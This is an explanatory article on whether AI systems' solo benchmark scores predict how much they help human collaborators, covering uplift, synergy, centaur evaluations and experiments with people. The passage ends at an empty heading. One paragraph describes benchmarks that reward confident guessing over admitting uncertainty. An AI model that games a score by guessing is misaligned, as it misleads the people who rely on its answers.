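# Whether benchmark performance predicts how useful an AI system is to a human collaborator

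## Solo scores, joint performance and what "predicts" means

Developers and buyers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a system attempts without help and a program or a grader then marks. Many of those systems are later used by a person who asks the question, reads the answer, decides whether to believe it and carries on from there. A high benchmark score is evidence about the system, but whether it also predicts what the person will get done depends on what "predicts" means.

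### From a fixed test to a solo score

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset represents a task, such as answering chemistry questions or repairing a faulty program. The metric summarizes the system's successes and failures on individual outputs as one number. When the system produces those outputs with no person involved, that number is its solo score. For example, a system that gets 80 of 100 questions right on its own has a solo score of 80.

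This definition doesn't exclude people. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) restates it so that the test data may include interactions with humans. But a benchmark has to stay the same, or nobody can tell whether a better result came from a better system or from easier questions. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) therefore forbids adding to the dataset or cleaning it up afterwards unless the benchmark's own rules allow it. People differ in skill, get tired, and learn from earlier questions how to handle later ones, so solo scores are comparable partly because they leave people out.

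It also makes the scores quick to get. Benchmarks began in the 1960s, when computer buyers used them to compare machines on sample jobs. The modern form grew out of speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA and IBM promoted the approach now known as the Common Task Framework. It had public training data, a set of competitors and a referee who scored every entry by the same rule. According to Raji and colleagues, this let researchers who had updated their results twice a year check an idea every hour.

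That speed is why developers train and select on solo scores. A company building a language model must choose among mixtures of training data, settings for the training run and dozens of saved versions of the model, and it cannot recruit users to test every option. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, from a course on how developers refine language models, describes all of these choices, including which version to release, as based on benchmark numbers. Studies with people need ethical approval, recruitment and a lot of coordination. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want many more such studies, but they concede in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that standalone tests are fast and cheap and work at a scale that human trials cannot match.

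*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) argues that a task used to compare competing systems should match the real use, and that its data should resemble what the system will encounter there. A convenient solo test can cover the right subject matter without reproducing the situation in which the system will be used. For example, it may include exactly the chemistry a student needs, but not her half-formed question or what she does with the reply.

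### Joint performance, uplift and synergy

Write P(H) for what a person achieves alone on some task, P(A) for the AI system's solo score, and P(H+A) for joint performance, meaning what the two achieve together. (The plus sign stands for working together, not for addition.) All three need the same questions and the same marking. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, write out two differences between them:

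uplift = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Uplift, which they and many others call augmentation, is the gain over the unaided person. Synergy is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone, so it can never exceed uplift. If the person is stronger, the two measures are equal. If the system is stronger, synergy is smaller than uplift by the system's lead, P(A) − P(H). A strong system can therefore help a person a lot even when the pair does worse than the system alone.

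Ciancarini and Pareschi take the distinction from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. One research team covered in the review ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface and participant pool and an AI system that was 73% accurate each time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, an uplift of 14 points and a synergy of −4. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system, so uplift and synergy were both 9 points.

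The hotel reviews show the more common pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI and found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, across 1,955 comparisons. They fell short of the better of the two solo results, the person's or the AI's, by 0.35 standard deviations, across 171 comparisons. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the second decimal place deserves little weight. The directions of the two effects are more reliable, because the 2024 review found the same ones in an almost entirely different set of studies. The second count is small because fewer than one comparison in ten included a figure for the AI working alone, which is needed to calculate synergy.

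Which of the two differences matters depends on whether the person can be left out. Where the law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, the AI can't be used alone, so uplift is the relevant difference. Where a firm could let the system run by itself, negative synergy means that involving the human lowers performance on the measure in question.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Benchmarks predict usefulness" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. To illustrate the differences, suppose a person scores 50 alone on some task and then works with each of four systems.

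| System (invented) | Solo score | Joint performance | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 20 | −10 |
| C | 90 | 71 | 21 | −19 |
| D | 75 | 78 | 28 | 3 |

The most modest claim is that, of two systems, the one with the higher solo score makes the better partner. This holds for A, B and C, which come in the same order on both measures, with a correlation of 0.97 between solo score and joint performance. D, which perhaps sets out its reasoning in a form that the person can check, ranks third of the four by solo score but first as a partner. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.54. A buyer who picks the system with the highest solo score gets C and a joint result of 71, when D would have given 78.

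Solo ability and teamwork also diverge somewhat in real systems, at least in teams made up of machines. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 240 team tasks, in which a colleague might push for an unsafe shortcut or fall silent while holding the one fact everyone needed. General capability explained much of the teamwork score, yet models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points. GLM-5.3 could solve 216 of the tasks alone but scored 45.8 as a teammate, while Kimi K3.1 Pro could solve 201 and scored 59.9. The colleagues were scripts and language models, not people. The study also scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, to remove solo ability from the result. The scores therefore describe conduct in a team, and a very capable model with poor conduct might still leave its team better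 off.

A stronger claim is that equal gains in solo score bring equal gains in uplift. This can fail even when systems with higher solo scores give more uplift. Moving from A to B adds 20 points of solo score and 8 of uplift, while moving from B to C adds 10 points of solo score and only 1 of uplift. C makes 10 mistakes per hundred questions, half as many as B, but a person working with C still makes 29, compared with 30 when working with B. If the person sees the system's answer to every question before settling on one, they must have answered wrongly on at least 19 questions that C got right, and more solo accuracy would do little to prevent those mistakes.

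(Strictly, prediction does not need equal gains. A curve that flattens would serve just as well, provided somebody had measured it for the task in hand. Announcements of a new model's scores do not usually come with such a curve, and readers tend to supply a straight line.)

A solo score and an average joint result both cover many questions, and the joint result usually covers many people as well, but someone deciding whether to use a system wants to know about one problem and one person. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), annotators marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, first alone and then with an AI model. Their average F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.56. One annotator working with the model stayed near 0.43, about the average without it. Everyone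 used the same model, so its solo score could not have predicted who would gain.

The same problem appears across whole experiments. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, about 93% of the variation in measured uplift reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, and they warn against using the pooled average to forecast the uplift in any one application. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability a poor proxy for effects on people, because models with similar scores can behave differently and produce different outcomes for different users. A solo score is also a total, so it can't show which questions a system got wrong. Two systems can each get 80 out of 100 and miss a different 20, and it matters a lot to the user whether she would catch those mistakes.

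The remaining claim is that the link survives once developers optimise the score. This is the hardest claim to support, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet and that will be built partly to raise the score. Suppose a developer has built D and has no data on people. Each training change that raises the solo score looks like progress. If those changes lead to something like C, the developer will see the solo score rise by 15 points but will not see the person's result fall by 7.

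A good correlation among existing systems does not rule this out. Earlier systems may have improved on both measures for a common reason, such as knowing more chemistry. Training can also raise a score in ways that don't help a human reader, such as favouring answers that skip the steps she would need in order to check them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Keeping the test questions secret does not solve the problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* includes separation from the training data in its definition of a test dataset, and that separation does stop a system from scoring well by memory. But D's successor could be better on questions it has never seen and still be harder to work with. To find out whether this happens, someone has to train systems for solo performance and then measure what their human partners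 achieve with them.

### More than one thing to predict

The discussion so far treats joint performance as one number, which favors the benchmarks. People also want to finish sooner or with less effort, and to notice when the system is wrong. Suppose the person in the invented example needs an hour with D and ten minutes with C. Many offices would choose C despite its lower joint score. The solo ranking would then have identified the right system, even though it did not measure time.

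Kulveit and colleagues list about a dozen such qualities, including time spent, mental effort, recovery from misunderstandings and whether people rely on the system when they should. How much each quality matters depends on how the person and the system work together. An editor reworking an AI draft needs text that is easy to revise, while a supervisor of automated decisions needs to catch the bad ones and stay attentive through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. No formula combines these qualities into a single score. Vaccaro and colleagues put speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common statistical scale to pool them, but say this does not make them interchangeable in practical decisions.

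Learning from an AI system is harder to assess because there is no baseline for the system alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite chess grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player. The grandmasters then solved positions without the program and did better than before. This improvement is a kind of uplift, with each grandmaster's earlier result as the baseline. Synergy has no meaning here, because there is no score for how much a chess program learns from a lesson meant for a grandmaster. AlphaZero's playing strength explains why there was something to learn from it, but doesn't measure how much the four grandmasters could learn.

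## Four views on benchmark scores and partnership

People who build and study AI systems disagree about how much the gap between solo scores and joint performance matters. Some expect the gap to stay small, because whatever makes a system better alone will usually make it more helpful too. Others think being a good partner is a separate trait, which solo tests can miss or even discourage. Several economists and computer scientists want benchmarks to score the human-AI team instead of the AI system. Some developers regard the team as temporary, which would make autonomous performance the right target. A person can hold more than one of these views, and the same economist's experiments appear below in support of two of them.

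### Capability carries over

The usual argument for solo benchmarks is that most of what makes a system useful also makes it score well. Someone asking whether two drugs interact needs a correct answer before anything else. A system that knows more can answer more of her questions, and if it makes fewer mistakes, she spends less time finding them. Communication may improve too, because interpreting a half-formed question or pitching an explanation at the right level takes knowledge of language and people, which a language model acquires from the same training that teaches it pharmacology. If so, the system with the best solo score will usually be the best partner, and the exceptions will be too few to justify a second, much slower kind of test.

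People assume the carry-over view more often than they argue for it. Kulveit and colleagues complain that the field often treats solo performance as "the only question worth asking". Some of the most direct evidence for the view comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), in which the Yale economist Ali Merali randomly assigned 300 translators to one of 13 language models of very different strength or to no model. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, the translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. A tenfold increase cut the time taken by 21.1% for translators who had been slower on a first task without help, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

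That last result is some evidence against the view that stronger systems are harder for weaker people to work with. But translation is an easy case for collaboration, because the model produces a finished text, the translator can compare it with the original line by line, and nobody has to continue a half-executed plan. Training compute is also only a proxy for benchmark scores, although the two tend to rise together.

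*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, moved the experiment to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Models released a year later cut the time per task by about 8%. The saving was 10.7% for analysis and writing, and 4.8% for tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The separate effect of training compute was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Stronger models did not improve the quality of the finished work, a result that people who expect AI systems to replace such teams can also cite.

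Merali presents the later study as an answer to calls for testing people and AI together, not as a defense of solo benchmarks. His results are not evidence for or against the claim that general gains include better communication, which is the least tested part of the carry-over view. Time and grades would improve in the same way if larger models made fewer mistakes but gave no better explanations than small ones.

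### Partnership as a separate trait

One view is that an AI system's best policy (its rule for choosing actions) for working alone can differ from its best policy for working in a team. A system acting alone can choose a first step that succeeds only if the next ten steps are exactly right, because it will take those steps itself. With a weaker partner, the same first step may be a blunder. Karim Hamade, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and their colleagues base this view on chess. They built programs that were weaker than a leading engine in ordinary play but better than it when a much weaker player chose some of the moves. They call this ability skill-compatibility and regard it as measurably distinct from playing strength.

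An AI that gives advice raises a different problem, because the person has to decide when to take it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues argued in 2021 that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because predictable performance can be worth a small loss of accuracy. Kulveit and colleagues cite them for the finding that making a system more accurate can lower the team's results, since people struggle to predict very complex models.

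A system can score higher on its own and still become less useful to the person working with it. Suppose a system reads 100 invoices and gets all 90 printed ones right and all 10 handwritten ones wrong. A bookkeeper soon learns to read the handwritten ones herself, and the pair makes no mistakes. A new version scores 95 instead of 90, but its 5 errors could be on any of the invoices, so she must now check all 100 or let 5 mistakes through.

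Solo benchmarks can also reward habits that a partner should not have. If wrong answers are not penalized, a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. A developer who selects for the score will therefore select for guessing, but the user would rather be told when the system doesn't know. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, although a good partner asks clarifying questions and says when it is unsure.

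*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether AI systems rank the same way when assisting as when working alone, though it involved no people. Several language models each completed seven tasks drawn from real work, then wrote guidance for a weaker language model to do the same tasks. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs without knowing where they came from. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the model that did best alone was not the best assistant on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without help than with guidance from any of the other models. *CentaurBench* calls automation ability "an incomplete proxy for assistance quality".

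Someone who thinks capability carries over can reasonably reply that a person with access to a strong model doesn't have to settle for written guidance. She can ask for the finished report, as Merali's translators could ask for the finished translation, and get nearly the full benefit of the model's solo ability. She can also ask a follow-up question when the guidance confuses her. The result is strongest as evidence about work that the weaker partner must do itself. The weaker partners were language models, so showing how far the result applies to people would require testing people in that role.

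What developers should do also depends on how partnership relates to solo ability. If the two vary independently, developers can keep their current benchmarks and add one for partnership. But if training for solo performance makes a system a worse partner, the added benchmark will only measure the harm unless developers also change what they train for.

### The team as the unit of evaluation

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose that researchers should increasingly run "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They expect these tests to be harder and more realistic than existing ones, and to let researchers directly measure qualities, such as helpfulness, that require a human participant. Their main argument is that developers improve whatever the field measures. If it measures how well language models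 do human tasks, the models will get better at those tasks and no better at working with humans. On the project's page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, Haupt says that "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

The page specifies what such an evaluation must fix in advance. It must state who the human participants are and what training they may have, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how the scoring works, including any limits on time and computing. Ranking the models then takes a formula that the authors borrow from economics:

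Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the team's performance with model i. K is the model's budget, in computing power or in tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), and L is human time in minutes. Economists use the same letters for capital and labor. In the notation of uplift and synergy, fᵢ(0, L) is P(H), fᵢ(K, 0) is P(A) and fᵢ(K, L) is P(H+A). The formula also accounts for resources, so it distinguishes a result of 80 after five minutes of a nurse's attention from the same result after an hour. The rate of change ∂fᵢ/∂L is how much one more minute would add.

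There may therefore be no single best model. One system might be the better partner for someone with two minutes, and another for someone with thirty, because its output is more useful when read closely. A leaderboard would have to choose one amount of human time or publish results for several. The formula also allows for cases where people don't help. If one more minute of human attention makes the result worse, ∂fᵢ/∂L is negative, and a centaur evaluation will show it. The inventors of centaur evaluations want AI that augments people, but the test could produce evidence against their position.

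Human involvement alone doesn't make a benchmark a centaur evaluation. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, present a benchmark of 322 paid jobs from the site and describe it as human-centered. Expert freelancers write 5 to 20 marking criteria for each job and grade the submissions against them, which gives a much more detailed assessment than a pass or fail. When an AI agent produces the submission alone, however, the grade is still a solo score, however many experts contributed to it. The grading scheme measures joint performance only when it is applied to work that a person and an AI system produced together, which it can also accept.

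Kulveit and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Haupt and Brynjolfsson, for somewhat different reasons. Haupt and Brynjolfsson say they want an economy in which human labor stays relevant. Kulveit and colleagues share the economic worry, but they also expect team evaluation to produce AI systems with better social abilities. Technology that complements workers tends to raise their productivity and can raise wages, while technology that substitutes for them can push wages down. Kulveit and colleagues think that benchmarks which pit AI against people steer developers towards substitution without anyone having decided on it. They also point out that safety researchers already evaluate teams in one area. A test of whether a chatbot could help somebody design a biological weapon measures what a person can do with the system, and testing the chatbot alone would greatly underestimate the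 danger.

They would keep solo tests. A self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself, they argue, even though other drivers share the road with it and human operators watch over the fleet. Their proposal has three tiers, which differ in cost and purpose. Solo benchmarks would screen systems for basic capability. Simulated users, scripts or language models standing in for people, would let developers try many collaboration designs at moderate cost. Tests with real participants would be reserved for systems close to release, or for establishing what teams can do in a new field.

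This is also most of their answer on cost, since most model versions would not need a human trial. They add that laboratories could share platforms for running such tests and split the expense. They cite two precedents: LMArena, a leaderboard based on the public's comparisons of chatbots' answers, and the companies that recruit patients for clinical trials. LMArena shows that large numbers of people will take part, but choosing the more pleasing of two answers is a much smaller job than finishing a piece of work with a chatbot. It is therefore weaker evidence that a crowd can supply the measurements the proposal needs.

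Another objection is that this work is just human-computer interaction (HCI), a field that has studied for decades how people use software and has methods ready to borrow. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those methods don't scale. HCI researchers have sound ways of measuring trust or mental effort, but these require questionnaires, trained observers or sessions in which participants think aloud. None of these works for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Developers would have to infer the quality of a collaboration from its logs, and before training on that signal, they would need to know that it measures quality accurately. Nobody has solved this problem in general. Kulveit and colleagues think good team benchmarks could come first and would give people a reason to solve it.

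Their paper warns that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the variety of real people, and recommends using simulations only for screening and early design. But a developer under pressure will optimize for whichever tests give results overnight, which in this scheme are solo benchmarks and simulated users. The resulting system could work very well with simulated users but poorly with real people. The tests with real participants would then have to catch the problem at the end, when changing course is hardest.

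For a first trial, they suggest using reported problems from open-source software projects. People would work on these alone or with an AI system, either at the same time or in turns, and the AI system would also try them alone. Researchers could then measure both uplift and synergy on the same tasks. Participants would also solve other problems unaided before and after, to test whether they had learned anything. The Stanford page lists the lab's own centaur evaluations as still in preparation, so the case for team benchmarks currently rests more on argument than on results from them.

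### Collaboration as a passing phase

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that software engineering is in its "centaur phase", according to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026). An engineer with an AI agent may currently outperform either one alone, much as a chess player with a computer could once beat any computer. Amodei argues that this phase may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. He offers no advice on benchmarks, but his forecast has implications for them. If AI systems will soon do the job better without us, then their solo scores measure what will matter, and a large investment in testing human-AI teams would produce results just as those teams were disappearing.

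In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between building autonomous agents and building tools that assist people "a false choice". All three work at Mechanize, a company whose declared aim is to automate the whole economy. They argue that agents that fully replace human labor will come because they will offer "immense utility that mere AI tools cannot", and that if one company declines to build them, another will. If this argument is right, a benchmark designed to favor assistance can at most delay the outcome, by steering the developers who follow it toward products that the market will abandon.

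There is a simple piece of arithmetic behind the idea that people come to add error. Let a be the share of questions that an AI system gets right. A person looks over its answers, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones. Then:

joint performance = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

She improves on the system only if (1 − a)c is greater than ab, which means c/b must be greater than a/(1 − a). That threshold is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If she corrects 40% of the mistakes and spoils 5% of the right answers, her ratio is 8. The pair then scores 84 with a system that scores 80 alone, 89.5 with one that scores 90, and about 92 with one that scores 95. Her skill and habits are the same in each case, but a better system leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

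In this example, the joint result still rises each time, from 84 to 89.5 to 92. The disagreement is about whether to keep the partner, since someone who believes in carry-over could accept all these numbers and still rank partners by solo score.

Merali's 2025 experiment comes close to the situation Amodei predicts. On analysis and writing tasks, graders gave unaided professionals an average of 3.5 out of 7. The weakest models scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and the strongest scored roughly 5 to 6. Professionals working with a model scored about 4.3, whichever model they used. Uplift therefore stayed at about 0.8 points, while synergy fell from about +0.7 with the weakest models to between −0.7 and −1.7 with the strongest. Merali concludes that the link between better models and better work is "broken by the human user".

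This is striking because a grade of 5 or more doubled the participants' pay, and anyone who had submitted a strong model's answer unchanged would probably have earned the bonus. The arithmetic above does not explain it, since a person with fixed habits would still have got better results from a better model. Merali offers two explanations. Users may stop once the work reaches a standard they accept, in which case higher stakes or a better interface could help. Or they may be able to improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and make much better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. A third possibility is that they asked the model to do only part of the task and never saw the answer that earned it a 6. The grades alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

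Even if this result is robust, it doesn't show whether the fault lies with people or with their tools. *A Better Way to Think About AI*, a 2025 Atlantic essay by David Autor and James Manyika, uses radiology as its example. The software gives the radiologist its best guess, and she can accept it or go with her own judgment. Its designers built it to automate a task, but a radiologist's job as a whole still can't be automated. A system built for collaboration might work better with the same radiologist. It would help her raise c without raising b, for instance by showing her which cases call for information about the patient that she has and the software lacks.

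Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, instead disputes the claim of inevitability. In a guest post for the Cosmos Institute responding to the Mechanize essay, he argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others and so influence the direction of AI development. Barnett and colleagues have an obvious commercial interest in their conclusion, but Drago also runs a company, so considering motives does little to show which side is right.

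Cost may keep people involved for longer than AI's limitations would. In a model by Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), automation is a matter of degree, and a firm chooses the level of AI accuracy that minimizes its total costs. Depending on the task, the cheapest option may be workers alone, AI alone or a mixture. A firm might therefore buy a system that is right nine times out of ten and pay somebody to handle the rest, even though a better system exists. The period of partnership also need not end in every field at once. Nearly half of AI agent activity is in software engineering, according to an Anthropic report cited by Axios, so forecasts based on programming are less informative about nursing or law.

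### Where the views part

The dispute over whether solo scores correctly rank systems as partners is the easiest to settle in principle. Researchers would give comparable groups of people different systems for the same tasks and check whether the systems rank in the same order by joint performance as by solo score. A match across many kinds of work, including work that people must continue themselves, would be strong evidence against treating partnership as a separate trait. Frequent reversals among the strongest systems would damage the carry-over view, because buyers choose between those systems and would gain little from a score that only reliably ranks a 2026 model above a 2022 one.

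One clean comparison, with the same partner and different systems, is enough to show that the system that performs best alone can do worse in a team. People who think benchmark performance carries over to teamwork can accept that this happens in games and still doubt that it matters in an office. They should reconsider if the stronger system does worse in ordinary work with people because its partner can't follow or continue what it did. Those who regard partnership as separate from benchmark performance should become less confident if the effect disappears once the system can explain its plan, or once the partner is a reasonably competent adult instead of a deliberately weakened chess program.

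The most important question for developers is whether making a system more compatible with partners makes it less capable alone. To find out, they would need to train two versions of one system from the same starting point, one to perform well alone and the other to work with a weaker partner, and then test both versions alone and with a partner. If the second version does just as well alone, even someone who expects the partnership to end soon has little reason to object to training for compatibility. If it does much worse, companies that compete on solo scores will be reluctant to accept the loss, and the case for changing the benchmarks will be stronger but harder to act on. Developers may be able to avoid this trade-off by improving teamwork through the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act, an option Kulveit and colleagues mention. They could then switch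 on the collaborative behavior only when the system is working with a person.

The dispute over the cost of team evaluation depends on how closely results from simulated users match results from real people. If both rank systems in the same order and expose the same failures, the cost objection is much weaker. The comparison has to include systems that developers have trained against the simulation, because the agreement may not hold after that training. If it doesn't, advocates of team benchmarks can still ask for human trials before release, but they would have no fast alternative to solo scores during development, when developers make most of the decisions that shape a system.

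Measuring synergy on the same tasks over several generations of systems would show whether the person still contributes. People who regard collaboration as a passing phase expect synergy to fall below zero and stay there. They should reconsider if it recovers when participants get more practice or a system designed for them. Advocates of human-AI teams should reconsider if synergy stays negative even under those conditions, with real experts who have information the system lacks. Usage figures are a poor substitute for either result. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic classification puts 52% of tasks in the human-augmenting category, up from 47% in 2025. That shows many people still work with the system, but not whether they make its answers better or worse.

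## Studies of people working with different models

Few experiments compare people working with different AI systems. Most compare people who have one assistant with people who have none, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring assistant would have helped more. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 earlier studies of programmers working with language models, each of which used only one model. The experiments below vary the system. They provide evidence on all four meanings of "benchmarks predict usefulness", but much more on some than on others.

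### Whether the higher-scoring system helps more

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, turned an ordinary benchmark into a test with people. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and recruited 650 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each participant got an unnamed chatbot, which ran at random on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller and weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants worked on math, physics or moral judgment. They answered three questions alone and then nine with the chatbot, earning ten cents for each correct answer on top of a five-dollar fee. About half of them had to try each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, while the others went straight to it. (The published dataset also includes two pilot studies, which bring it to 7,336 conversations.)

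The researchers also asked each model the same questions 50 times without a person involved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the participants who went straight to the chatbot. The column for people alone has a range because the two groups, one for each model, scored slightly differently.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
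|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 78–81 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school math | 41–45 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College math | 28–40 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 46–55 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73–79 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

People did better with GPT-4o in all five subjects, consistent with the solo scores. But judging by the standard errors Chang and colleagues report, only the lead in physics is clearly larger than sampling error. Among participants who tried each question alone first, the two groups tied at 90% in elementary math.

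The first pilot, with 100 people, also included GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o. Accuracy with the two models did not differ significantly, so the researchers dropped GPT-4o-mini to collect more answers on the others. That was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it removed the comparison between two fairly good systems, which looks most like the choice a buyer faces.

Mozannar and colleagues ran a similar comparison in programming. They gave 243 participants, four in five of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could in a web-based editor. Some had no AI help. Others had an assistant that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The assistants used two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama, 7b and 34b, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models are listed here from lowest to highest score on HumanEval,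 a benchmark of short programming problems marked by automatic tests.

Programmers without help spent an average of 400 seconds on a task. Those with CodeLlama-7b took about 10 seconds longer. The other models saved time, with savings of 64 seconds for CodeLlama-34b, 78 for GPT-3.5 and 60 for GPT-4o. The weakest model on the benchmark was the least useful, but the strongest came third of four. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the three savings are too close together to rank and only the one for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. GPT-4o also came out after the main experiment, so Mozannar and colleagues added its group later, without random assignment. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people finished.

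The programmers' own impressions put the models in yet another order. They accepted 5% of the inline suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from CodeLlama-7b, and they rated the larger model as less helpful, although people who used it worked faster. Several complained that it was slow in the chat window, where it took about ten seconds to reply and the other models took about five. So asking users which assistant they like can't replace a trial of this kind.

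Both experiments are consistent with the claim that a much stronger system is usually a better partner than a weak one. It remains unclear whether the stronger of two similar systems is also the better partner. Merali's trial with consultants, analysts and managers casts some doubt even on the claim about large differences, since the quality of their finished work hardly changed with the model they used.

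### How much of the lead survives

Averaged over the five subjects in the table, people got 57% of the questions right alone, 67% with Llama and 75% with GPT-4o. Llama alone got 61%, and GPT-4o alone got 85%. GPT-4o's lead of about 25 points shrank to 9 when people used the models, or 5 among the participants who tried each question first. The gap narrowed because people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did better than Llama alone.

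Part of the explanation at the top end is that GPT-4o often didn't give people the answers it could produce on its own. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which the person got a question wrong that the model had got right in all 50 solo attempts. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so people ignoring good advice accounts for only about a third of the failures. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question. People commonly asked a related but vaguer question that left out something essential, such as one of the numbers in a math problem.

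This undermines calculations based on how often people correct or spoil the system's answers, because they treat those answers as fixed. In a conversation, the answers depend partly on how the person asks.

People using a model also correctly answered some questions that the model got wrong in more than nine out of ten solo attempts. In nearly half of those conversations (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the model had given the correct answer. In others, the model was still wrong at the end and the person overruled it, which happened more often with Llama. A second copy of GPT-4o classified all these transcripts, so the percentages are approximate.

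One could object that Chang and colleagues caused much of the loss by blocking copy and paste, since someone with a written exam question would otherwise paste it in whole and get most of the accuracy the model has on its own. They reply that people's real questions are usually in their heads, with no text to copy. Both points seem right, which suggests that the loss will be small when a person has a complete written description of the problem and larger when she has to describe it herself.

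Chang and colleagues' results also depend on how the model is scored when it works alone. Many leaderboards make a model answer with a single letter because that is easy to mark. GPT-4o got 49% of the high-school math questions right under this rule. It got 85% when the researchers let it reply freely, as a chatbot would, and extracted the answer afterwards. The table uses this second kind of score. Averaged over models and subjects, the single-letter scores differed from joint performance by 21 points and the free-text scores by 10. About half of the gap between the single-letter benchmark and joint performance therefore came from the marking rule, which developers can change without recruiting participants.

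In the programming experiment, the gains in speed seem to shrink as benchmark scores rise. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' gains are not proportional to benchmark gains, and that beyond some point higher scores may not help in practice.

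That is the best reading of the averages, but the groups had only 25 to 35 people each, so the data make a straight line unlikely without ruling it out. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 22.8% runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and for the gain of 8.3% it runs from a loss of 11.2% to a gain of 24.6%. If the true gain from the smaller improvement were 2.8%, the low end of its interval, a straight line would predict a gain of about 12.5% from the larger one, which is well within its interval.

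Results on the benchmark and in the experiment might also differ because the models had less context in the experiment. On HumanEval the model receives the full description of the problem. In the experiment it received only what the programmer typed, and the chat assistants couldn't see the code in the editor either. Participants with every model complained about the lack of context, and a better model did not reduce these complaints by much. Help from AI cut the time for data manipulation by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but it lengthened the time for algorithmic problems, most of which came from HumanEval, by 11.4%. The assistants may therefore have been least useful on the kind of problem that the benchmark contains, but Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and they had deliberately included problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve.

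### One question and one person

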